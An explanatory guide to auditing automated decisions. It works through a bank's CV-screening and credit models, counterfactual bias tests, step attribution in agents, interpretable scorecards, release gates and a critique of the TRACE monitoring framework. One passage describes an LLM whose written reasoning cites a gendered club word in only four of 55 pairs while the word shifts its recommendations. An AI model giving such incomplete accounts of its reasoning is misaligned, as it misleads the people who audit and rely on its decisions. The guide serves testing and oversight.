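The bank now knows that the word reduced this candidate's chances, but it cannot conclude that the word caused the rejection of 12 April, because the model also rejects the candidate 24% of the time without it. The result also does not show how the word affects other candidates. This candidate was a borderline case, where small changes matter most.

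For a wider test, the bank runs 500 past CVs twice, once with "women's" in a line about a club and once without. The recommendations differ for 55 CVs. In 40 of these, only the version without the word gets an interview, and in 15, only the version with it does. If the word had no effect, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand tests. Adding the word lowers the interview rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8. If the model's reasoning cites the club in only four of the 55 pairs, the word is an unstated factor by Arcuschin and colleagues' definition.

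Published results can't replace this test, because the direction of a bias varies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 2,484 CVs in twelve versions with the same work history. Every model's average salary estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, whereas the interview decisions in Arcuschin and colleagues' test favoured women. Part of the salary gap came from descriptions such as "technical lead" in the male versions and "people manager" in the female ones.

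Removing names isn't enough either. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on 4,100 anonymised CVs and found that details about languages were enough to infer ethnicity. They also found that asking a model for an explanation may amplify its bias, so the bank should include its usual request for reasons when it tests its system.

### Which step made the difference?

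The CV test treats the system as a single unit. An **agent** is a system in which a language model takes several steps and selects what to do next. It might search for references, check a register and then write a recommendation. Mahale's method estimates how much each step contributed to one outcome.

The method goes back to one step and lets the system choose again, with the same information and the same model. It repeats this many times and compares the average outcome with what actually happened. It can treat the later steps in three ways:

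- **Fresh randomness:** they run again with new random choices.
- **Same randomness:** they run again with the random draws from the original run.
- **Direct effect:** they keep their original actions.

The difference between the last two is the step's effect through later steps. Mahale checks the method on a small artificial system. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. Two idle steps affect nothing. In the run below, the retrieval, the tool call and the outcome were all 1.

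| Step | Fresh randomness | Same randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Idle step before the tool call | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Repeating the first idle step with fresh randomness makes it appear as important as the retrieval, because the retrieval also gets a new random result. Reusing the original randomness removes this error.

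A step can have a total effect of 0 and still influence the outcome. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. In those runs, changing the retrieval raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other half by the same amount, so its total effect is exactly 0. A step that always makes the same choice also gets 0, however much that choice affects the outcome.

Mahale compares this method with an existing rule that picks the last step that could still change the outcome. That rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs, but in 52 of them the retrieval had the largest effect under the same randomness. Both answers are defensible. If the bank's agent had rejected someone after retrieving another person's reference, the existing rule might pick the final recommendation and Mahale's method the retrieval. The bank would have to state which question it is answering.

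### The record this method needs

Mahale's proposed record has twelve requirements in three levels. Many existing monitoring tools already reach the first.

| Level | What the record contains | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order, type, inputs and outputs of every step; the rule that produced the outcome | Reconstructing what happened |
| 2 | Source of each random choice; probabilities of the possible outputs; software and hardware; side effects of each tool; outside data with the time of reading | Rerunning one step while holding the rest fixed |
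| 3 | Retention for as long as the technical documentation; a shared identifier across companies; the sign of each effect and the number of undefined results | Letting someone else check and dispute the attribution |

The entry on side effects is needed so that a rerun does not send a second rejection email. Half of the twelve requirements only change what the provider records. Storing all inputs, outputs and outside data costs more as use grows. Keeping the probabilities is the most expensive requirement, and Mahale expects providers to resist it. The method still works without them, but its estimates are less certain. The most accurate way to match the randomness takes one extra model calculation per step.

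Mahale has not yet tested the method on a real agent or a language model, though an experiment on a live system is planned. A bank that rents its model would struggle to reach the second level, because the supplier controls the random choices, the probabilities and the hardware. The bank can still run the CV test, which needs only the prompt, a fixed model version and enough repetitions.

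## Designing a system whose reasons can be checked

The bank can test its CV system only from the outside, because it rents the model and can neither store nor inspect it. For its credit decisions it has more options. It could use a model simple enough to read, a complex model with tested explanations, or a complex model whose output is only advisory, with the decision left to a written rule or a person.

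### Three designs

| Design | What an auditor can verify | Main cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The whole calculation | Development time and sometimes accuracy | Tables of meaningful features, and decisions that people may contest |
| Complex model with tested explanations | The recorded output, and each statement that someone tests | New tests for every release | A clear gain in accuracy on the organisation's own data |
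| Complex model advises; a rule or person decides | The rule, or the reasons that the person wrote down | Staff time | Free text, small numbers of cases, or facts missing from the database |

An auditor can follow an interpretable model's calculation to see how it reached a result, without a separate explanation method. Most of the extra work comes before launch, when developers choose the features and look for a simple model that predicts well.

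With a complex model, the auditor can replay the output and check individual statements, such as the one about €840, by running the model again. But the auditor can't confirm that the bank has mentioned everything that mattered, because several hundred features have too many combinations to test.

The third design works best if the deciding rule uses facts rather than a complex model's score. For example, a complex model could choose which applications get an extra document check, while a readable model determines who gets a loan. The rule "refuse if the complex model gives 10% or more" is explicit, but it doesn't show the reasons behind the score. Even the better version needs monitoring, because if the complex model sends foreign applicants to the extra check more often, they will wait longer for a decision, and the readable model won't show why.

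If a person makes the decision, the bank can prove what reasons they wrote and when. Reasons written before the person sees the system's advice are better evidence, because people often follow a recommendation without noticing that it is biased. The bank can also measure the advice's influence, for example by having officers review 800 closed cases and showing them the advice in a random half. If they refuse 20% of the cases with advice and 12% of the others, the advice is changing decisions, even if nobody's written reasons mention it.

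Writing reasons for 10,000 applications, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one employee's time. This design therefore suits an employer with a few hundred job applications better than a bank making consumer loans.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for the first design. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting them.

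Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If it matches the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. Even an explanation that correctly predicts the model's outputs may rely on different features from the model.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

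COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule. A provider can still follow the second voluntarily and put the results in its technical documentation, which must already describe its key design choices.

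The replies mostly narrow Rudin's claim. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, but adds that when better performance does require complexity, there is a trade-off between performance and interpretability. OVGU's university notice *Research paper published in IJIM* summarises research that found users don't necessarily understand an algorithm that experts call interpretable.

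Rudin's argument about wrong explanations is strongest against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. It is weaker against a single tested statement about the model, which can be completely true without describing the whole model. Benchmarks can help to test the claim about accuracy.

### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

The usual readable alternative is the **explainable boosting machine** (EBM). *InterpretML* (2019) describes it as an additive model with a separate curve for each feature. The software cycles through the features during training, one at a time and in very small steps, so that their order doesn't matter. An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of features.

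*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, four of them about credit. The table shows each model's **AUC**, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Best result for one kind of model |
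|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit lines (HELOC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |

The largest gap between the EBM and the best result is 0.009, on the German data, where scores varied by about 0.02 between test splits. These figures come from combinations of several tuned versions, which are harder to interpret than one model. With a single default configuration, the EBM scored 0.864, 0.790, 0.783 and 0.799, so a bank that wanted one interpretable model would have had almost the same scores.

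The result doesn't hold for every kind of data. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, the EBM's typical error was 1.94, compared with 1.45 for LightGBM and 1.07 for TabPFNv2, a model pretrained for tables. Across all 51 datasets, LightGBM's Elo rating was 240 points higher than the EBM's, which means it would be expected to outperform the EBM about 80% of the time. However, the EBM predicted medical insurance costs slightly better than LightGBM.

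*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) also found no strict trade-off for tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting amounts. For yes/no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's measured characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best on it. A bank therefore has to try several readable models on its own loans. Billa and colleagues also removed rows with missing values, which are common in loan applications.

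Competing models have improved quickly since then. **Tabular foundation models** are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its model roughly matched AutoGluon, which combines many models and had four hours to train, on a TabArena leaderboard. Four months later, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported leads of 136 and 505 Elo points over TabPFN-3 on two leaderboards.

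In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 default datasets. But logistic regression is a weak baseline, and the EBM also beat it, by 0.039, on the credit card data above. For a bank, the relevant comparison is between the newest models and a good additive model.

Researchers are also trying to make foundation models easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Another approach bases each prediction on similar past cases that people can inspect, much as version 4.2 bases its 14% on 500 past borrowers.

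A bank should compare candidate models on loans granted after those used for training. TabArena uses only random splits, which don't test whether a model still works when the economy changes. The bank should then convert the difference in performance into money. Suppose a complex model refuses as many people as a simpler one but avoids eight more defaults per 10,000 loans, and the bank loses €5,000 on each default. The complex model saves €40,000 per 10,000 loans, which the bank can compare with the cost of testing the model's explanations for every release.

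### The credit model as a scorecard

Version 4.2 is already small enough to read. The bank can also write its four percentages as a scorecard:

| Item | Points | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 4 |
| Debt payments above 35% of income | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payment in the past 12 months | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 more | 4 |
| Predicted default risk | | 14% |

The last 4 points are the combined effect, which has its own line on the scorecard. SHAP split these points evenly to arrive at its scores of 4 and 6. If the applicant reduces the debt payments far enough, the 2 points for debt and the 4 points for "both" disappear, leaving 8%. Without the missed payment, the 4 points for it and the 4 points for "both" disappear, leaving 6%. A reader can find both results by addition, without reference data or explanation software.

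Many real scorecards and EBMs add up log-odds instead of percentage points. On that scale, an item worth 0.5 raises a 4% risk to 6.4% and a 14% risk to 21%. The size of the combined effect also depends on the scale. If the bank added the two separate effects as log-odds, they would bring the risk for someone with both problems to 11.8%, and the line for "both" would only have to add the remaining 2.2 percentage points. The documentation should therefore state the scale and include a table that converts scores into risks.

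A developer might be tempted to remove the last line to make the model simpler. Rudin describes methods that search for the model *f* with the lowest total of errors and size:

$$\min_f\;\bigl(\text{share of cases misclassified by } f\bigr)+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra line stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. If the bank refitted the scorecard to its 10,000 loans without the line for "both", the four predicted risks would be 3.8%, 6.6%, 8.8% and 11.6%. At a cut-off of 10%, the bank would still refuse only the last group. The number of errors wouldn't change, so the formula would remove the line.

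The AUC would also stay at 0.60, because the four groups would keep their order. But the model would give the applicant a default risk of 11.6%, although 14% of similar borrowers had defaulted. If the bank later raised its cut-off to 12%, it would start lending to that group because of the missing line. The bank should therefore compare predicted and actual default rates for each group before it simplifies a model.

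### What a readable model leaves open

A scorecard can add up the points correctly even when the data entered are wrong. Rudin notes that errors are more likely with long questionnaires. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two items. A short model reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't reveal the ones that remain or make up for missing data, such as the repayment history of people the bank refused.

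A readable model can also still contain proxies for protected traits. A scorecard for version 4.1 would have had a visible line for time at the current address, but only comparing results between groups could show whether that line worked as a proxy. A readable model can even use a protected trait directly. The first of Rudin's three rules visibly applies only to men, but whether it should is a legal and moral question.

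A model can have too many terms to understand as a whole, even if each is easy to read. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and 300 features form 44,850. A letter to an applicant only has to include the terms that affected that applicant, but the developer and auditor have to understand the whole model. Limiting the number of terms before training is therefore more useful than calling the model "interpretable".

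*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares methods for training additive models and finds that equally accurate models can learn different or even contradictory patterns from the same data. One model might show risk rising steadily with age while another shows a sudden jump at 60. Each curve correctly describes its own model, but a bank that wants to draw conclusions about borrowers should train several models and look for patterns they share.

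### One path from the decision to the letter

Whichever model the bank chooses, it should produce each explanation from the same record as the decision. A separate dashboard that reads the live model and the current customer data can give a wrong answer even if both work correctly, as when the employee recalculated the features on 3 April. A joined system works in this order:

1. When the bank decides, its software writes a decision record with the inputs, versions, output and cut-off.
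2. The record points to a **pinned model**, a fixed file that the bank identifies by its fingerprint and never overwrites. A pointer to "the current model" would lead to version 4.3 in 2029.
3. When the applicant asks for reasons, the explanation software receives only the decision number, 0317. It loads the pinned model and replays the decision. If the inputs, score or decision don't match, it stops and passes the case to an employee.
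4. If they match, the software fills in the letter from the same record. It can't read live customer data, so it can't mix February's score with April's payment history.
5. It stores the letter with the explanation method, its settings and its limits, such as the model version and cut-off to which the advice applies.
6. A loan officer who didn't make the original decision compares the letter with the source documents. The officer can correct a fact and reopen the case.
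7. Before a new version reaches any applicant, it has to pass a **release gate**, a set of tests that covers all the earlier steps and blocks the release if one fails.

The officer's check is necessary because the replay would match even if a previous bank had wrongly reported the missed payment.

For version 4.2, the release gate can test all four combinations of answers. It should also test cases at the edges of the rules, such as debt payments of €840 and €841, or a payment missed exactly twelve months ago. It should then replay some old decisions to check that installing the new version hasn't broken access to earlier versions. For a complex model, the gate also runs the tests of its explanations, using limits the bank has set in advance.

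The bank should test whether the gate works. Buscemi and colleagues include chaos engineering among their checks, which means deliberately causing faults under realistic conditions to see how a system responds. The bank could swap in the model file from version 4.1, delete a source snapshot or reverse the order of the two answers. If the software still produces a letter, the gate does not catch that fault. Buscemi and colleagues also look for a human fallback, here an employee who can answer the applicant while the software is blocked.

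A named person should approve each release and be able to refuse it. If a test fails, even the day before a planned launch, the old version stays in service. Any exception needs a written reason and a second person's approval, because a release check that the project manager can switch off to meet a deadline gives an auditor very little assurance.

### What retraining must trigger

After retraining, the bank has to give the model a new version number and fingerprint, update the technical documentation, check the new percentages against the limits it set in advance, and run the whole release gate.

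The two versions of the scorecard are easy to compare. In version 4.3, the two separate items have swapped values, so high debt payments now add 4 points and a missed payment adds 2. Having both still adds 4 more. For a model with hundreds of features, an employee should look at every stored case that the two versions decide differently.

Retraining can also make earlier advice wrong, since a risk of 8% could rise to 10% within the planned limits. Before each release, the bank should test the advice in its recent letters on the new model. It can then warn the people whose advice no longer works, or honour the old terms for a fixed period.

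Some changes leave the model untouched but still require new tests:

| Change | What gets a new version | What the bank runs again |
|---|---|---|
| New percentages | Model | The whole release gate |
| Rent counts as a debt payment | Feature code | Input calculations, decisions, group comparisons and letters |
| Cut-off moves from 10% to 9% | Lending rule | Decisions, group comparisons and advice to applicants |
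| New explanation software or reference data | Explanation settings | Explanation tests and a sample of old letters |

### Monitoring explanations with TRACE

Explanations of a complex model can also get worse between releases. The model stays the same, but the applicants change, and some may fall outside the range in which the bank tested its explanations. Ordinary monitoring can miss this if the model's accuracy stays high.

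Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper from October, proposes a framework for this problem. It calls the share of decisions without a good enough explanation the "Explainability Debt Score". Each explanation gets a quality score between 0 and 1:

$$Q=0.5\,C+0.3\,A+0.2\,T$$

*C* measures how much of the variation in the output the top eight SHAP features account for. *A* measures how well SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of features. *T* measures how similar the explanations for comparable decisions stay from week to week. A decision counts towards the debt if *Q* is below 0.75.

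The organisation calculates the debt every week from 500 decisions, of which 60% are chosen at random and 40% are extra cases from high-risk groups. In the other six parts of the framework, it forecasts the trend, checks high-risk groups daily, looks for features whose values have shifted, asks experts whether they accept the explanations, triggers human review and chooses a remedy. The remedies range from restricting the system to replacing it with an interpretable model.

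Pathak, the sole author, has tested TRACE on one system, which checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Over twelve months, the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while accuracy stayed stable. Pathak says that the framework predicted a "breach" six months in advance, but several of the figures don't fit together:

- The stated limit is 0.25, so a score of 0.23 is not a breach.
- The reported trend is 0.008 a week, which would add about 0.41 in a year. The score rose by 0.12.
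- Transactions above $10,000 supposedly account for 0.18 of the 0.23. If they make up 12% of all transactions and 62% of them lack a good explanation, as Pathak reports, they would contribute only about 0.07.

The score fell from 0.20 to 0.19 when the organisation restricted the system, but reached 0.23 ten weeks later. The case study therefore doesn't show that the remedy worked. It also doesn't show that a low score predicts what an auditor will accept. Pathak plans tests in healthcare, law and recruitment. A provisional US patent application covers parts of the framework.

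A more basic problem with the quality score is that none of its three components checks what an explanation implies against what the model does. The bank's letter with "missed payment +6, debt payments +4" would get a perfect 1, because its two features cover all of the variation, SHAP and LIME rank them in the same order, and the scores for applicants with the same answers never change. Yet the same letter failed when the bank tested it by changing the inputs.

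Pathak's mapping to the AI Act isn't reliable either. It omits the postponement of Article 13 and presents that article as a duty to explain individual decisions on demand, which is closer to Article 86. The test case, fraud detection, is outside the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring, so it may not be a high-risk system.

Two ideas are still worth adopting. The bank should monitor its explanations separately from the model's accuracy, and it should check high-risk groups individually, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. Instead of using TRACE's score, it can count false statements in its refusal letters. Before each letter goes out, the software changes the inputs as the letter suggests and reruns the pinned model, which takes one extra run per suggestion. If the result contradicts the letter, an employee corrects it. A rise in these corrections is a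 sign that the bank's explanations need attention.

### Which evidence answers which question

People can ask four different questions about the refusal of 14 February 2028. The bank needs different evidence for each.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Decision record and copies of the source data | The model gave 14%, the cut-off was 10%, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal at 10:09 |
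| What did the model compute? | Replay of the pinned model, and the scorecard | 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 14 |
| What would change the result? | New runs of the same version with changed inputs | Debt payments of €840 or less, or no missed payment |
| Was the decision justified? | Checks of the facts, default rates with their uncertainty, comparisons between groups, and the reasons for the features and the cut-off | Of 500 similar borrowers, 70 defaulted; people still have to judge whether that is enough to refuse a loan |
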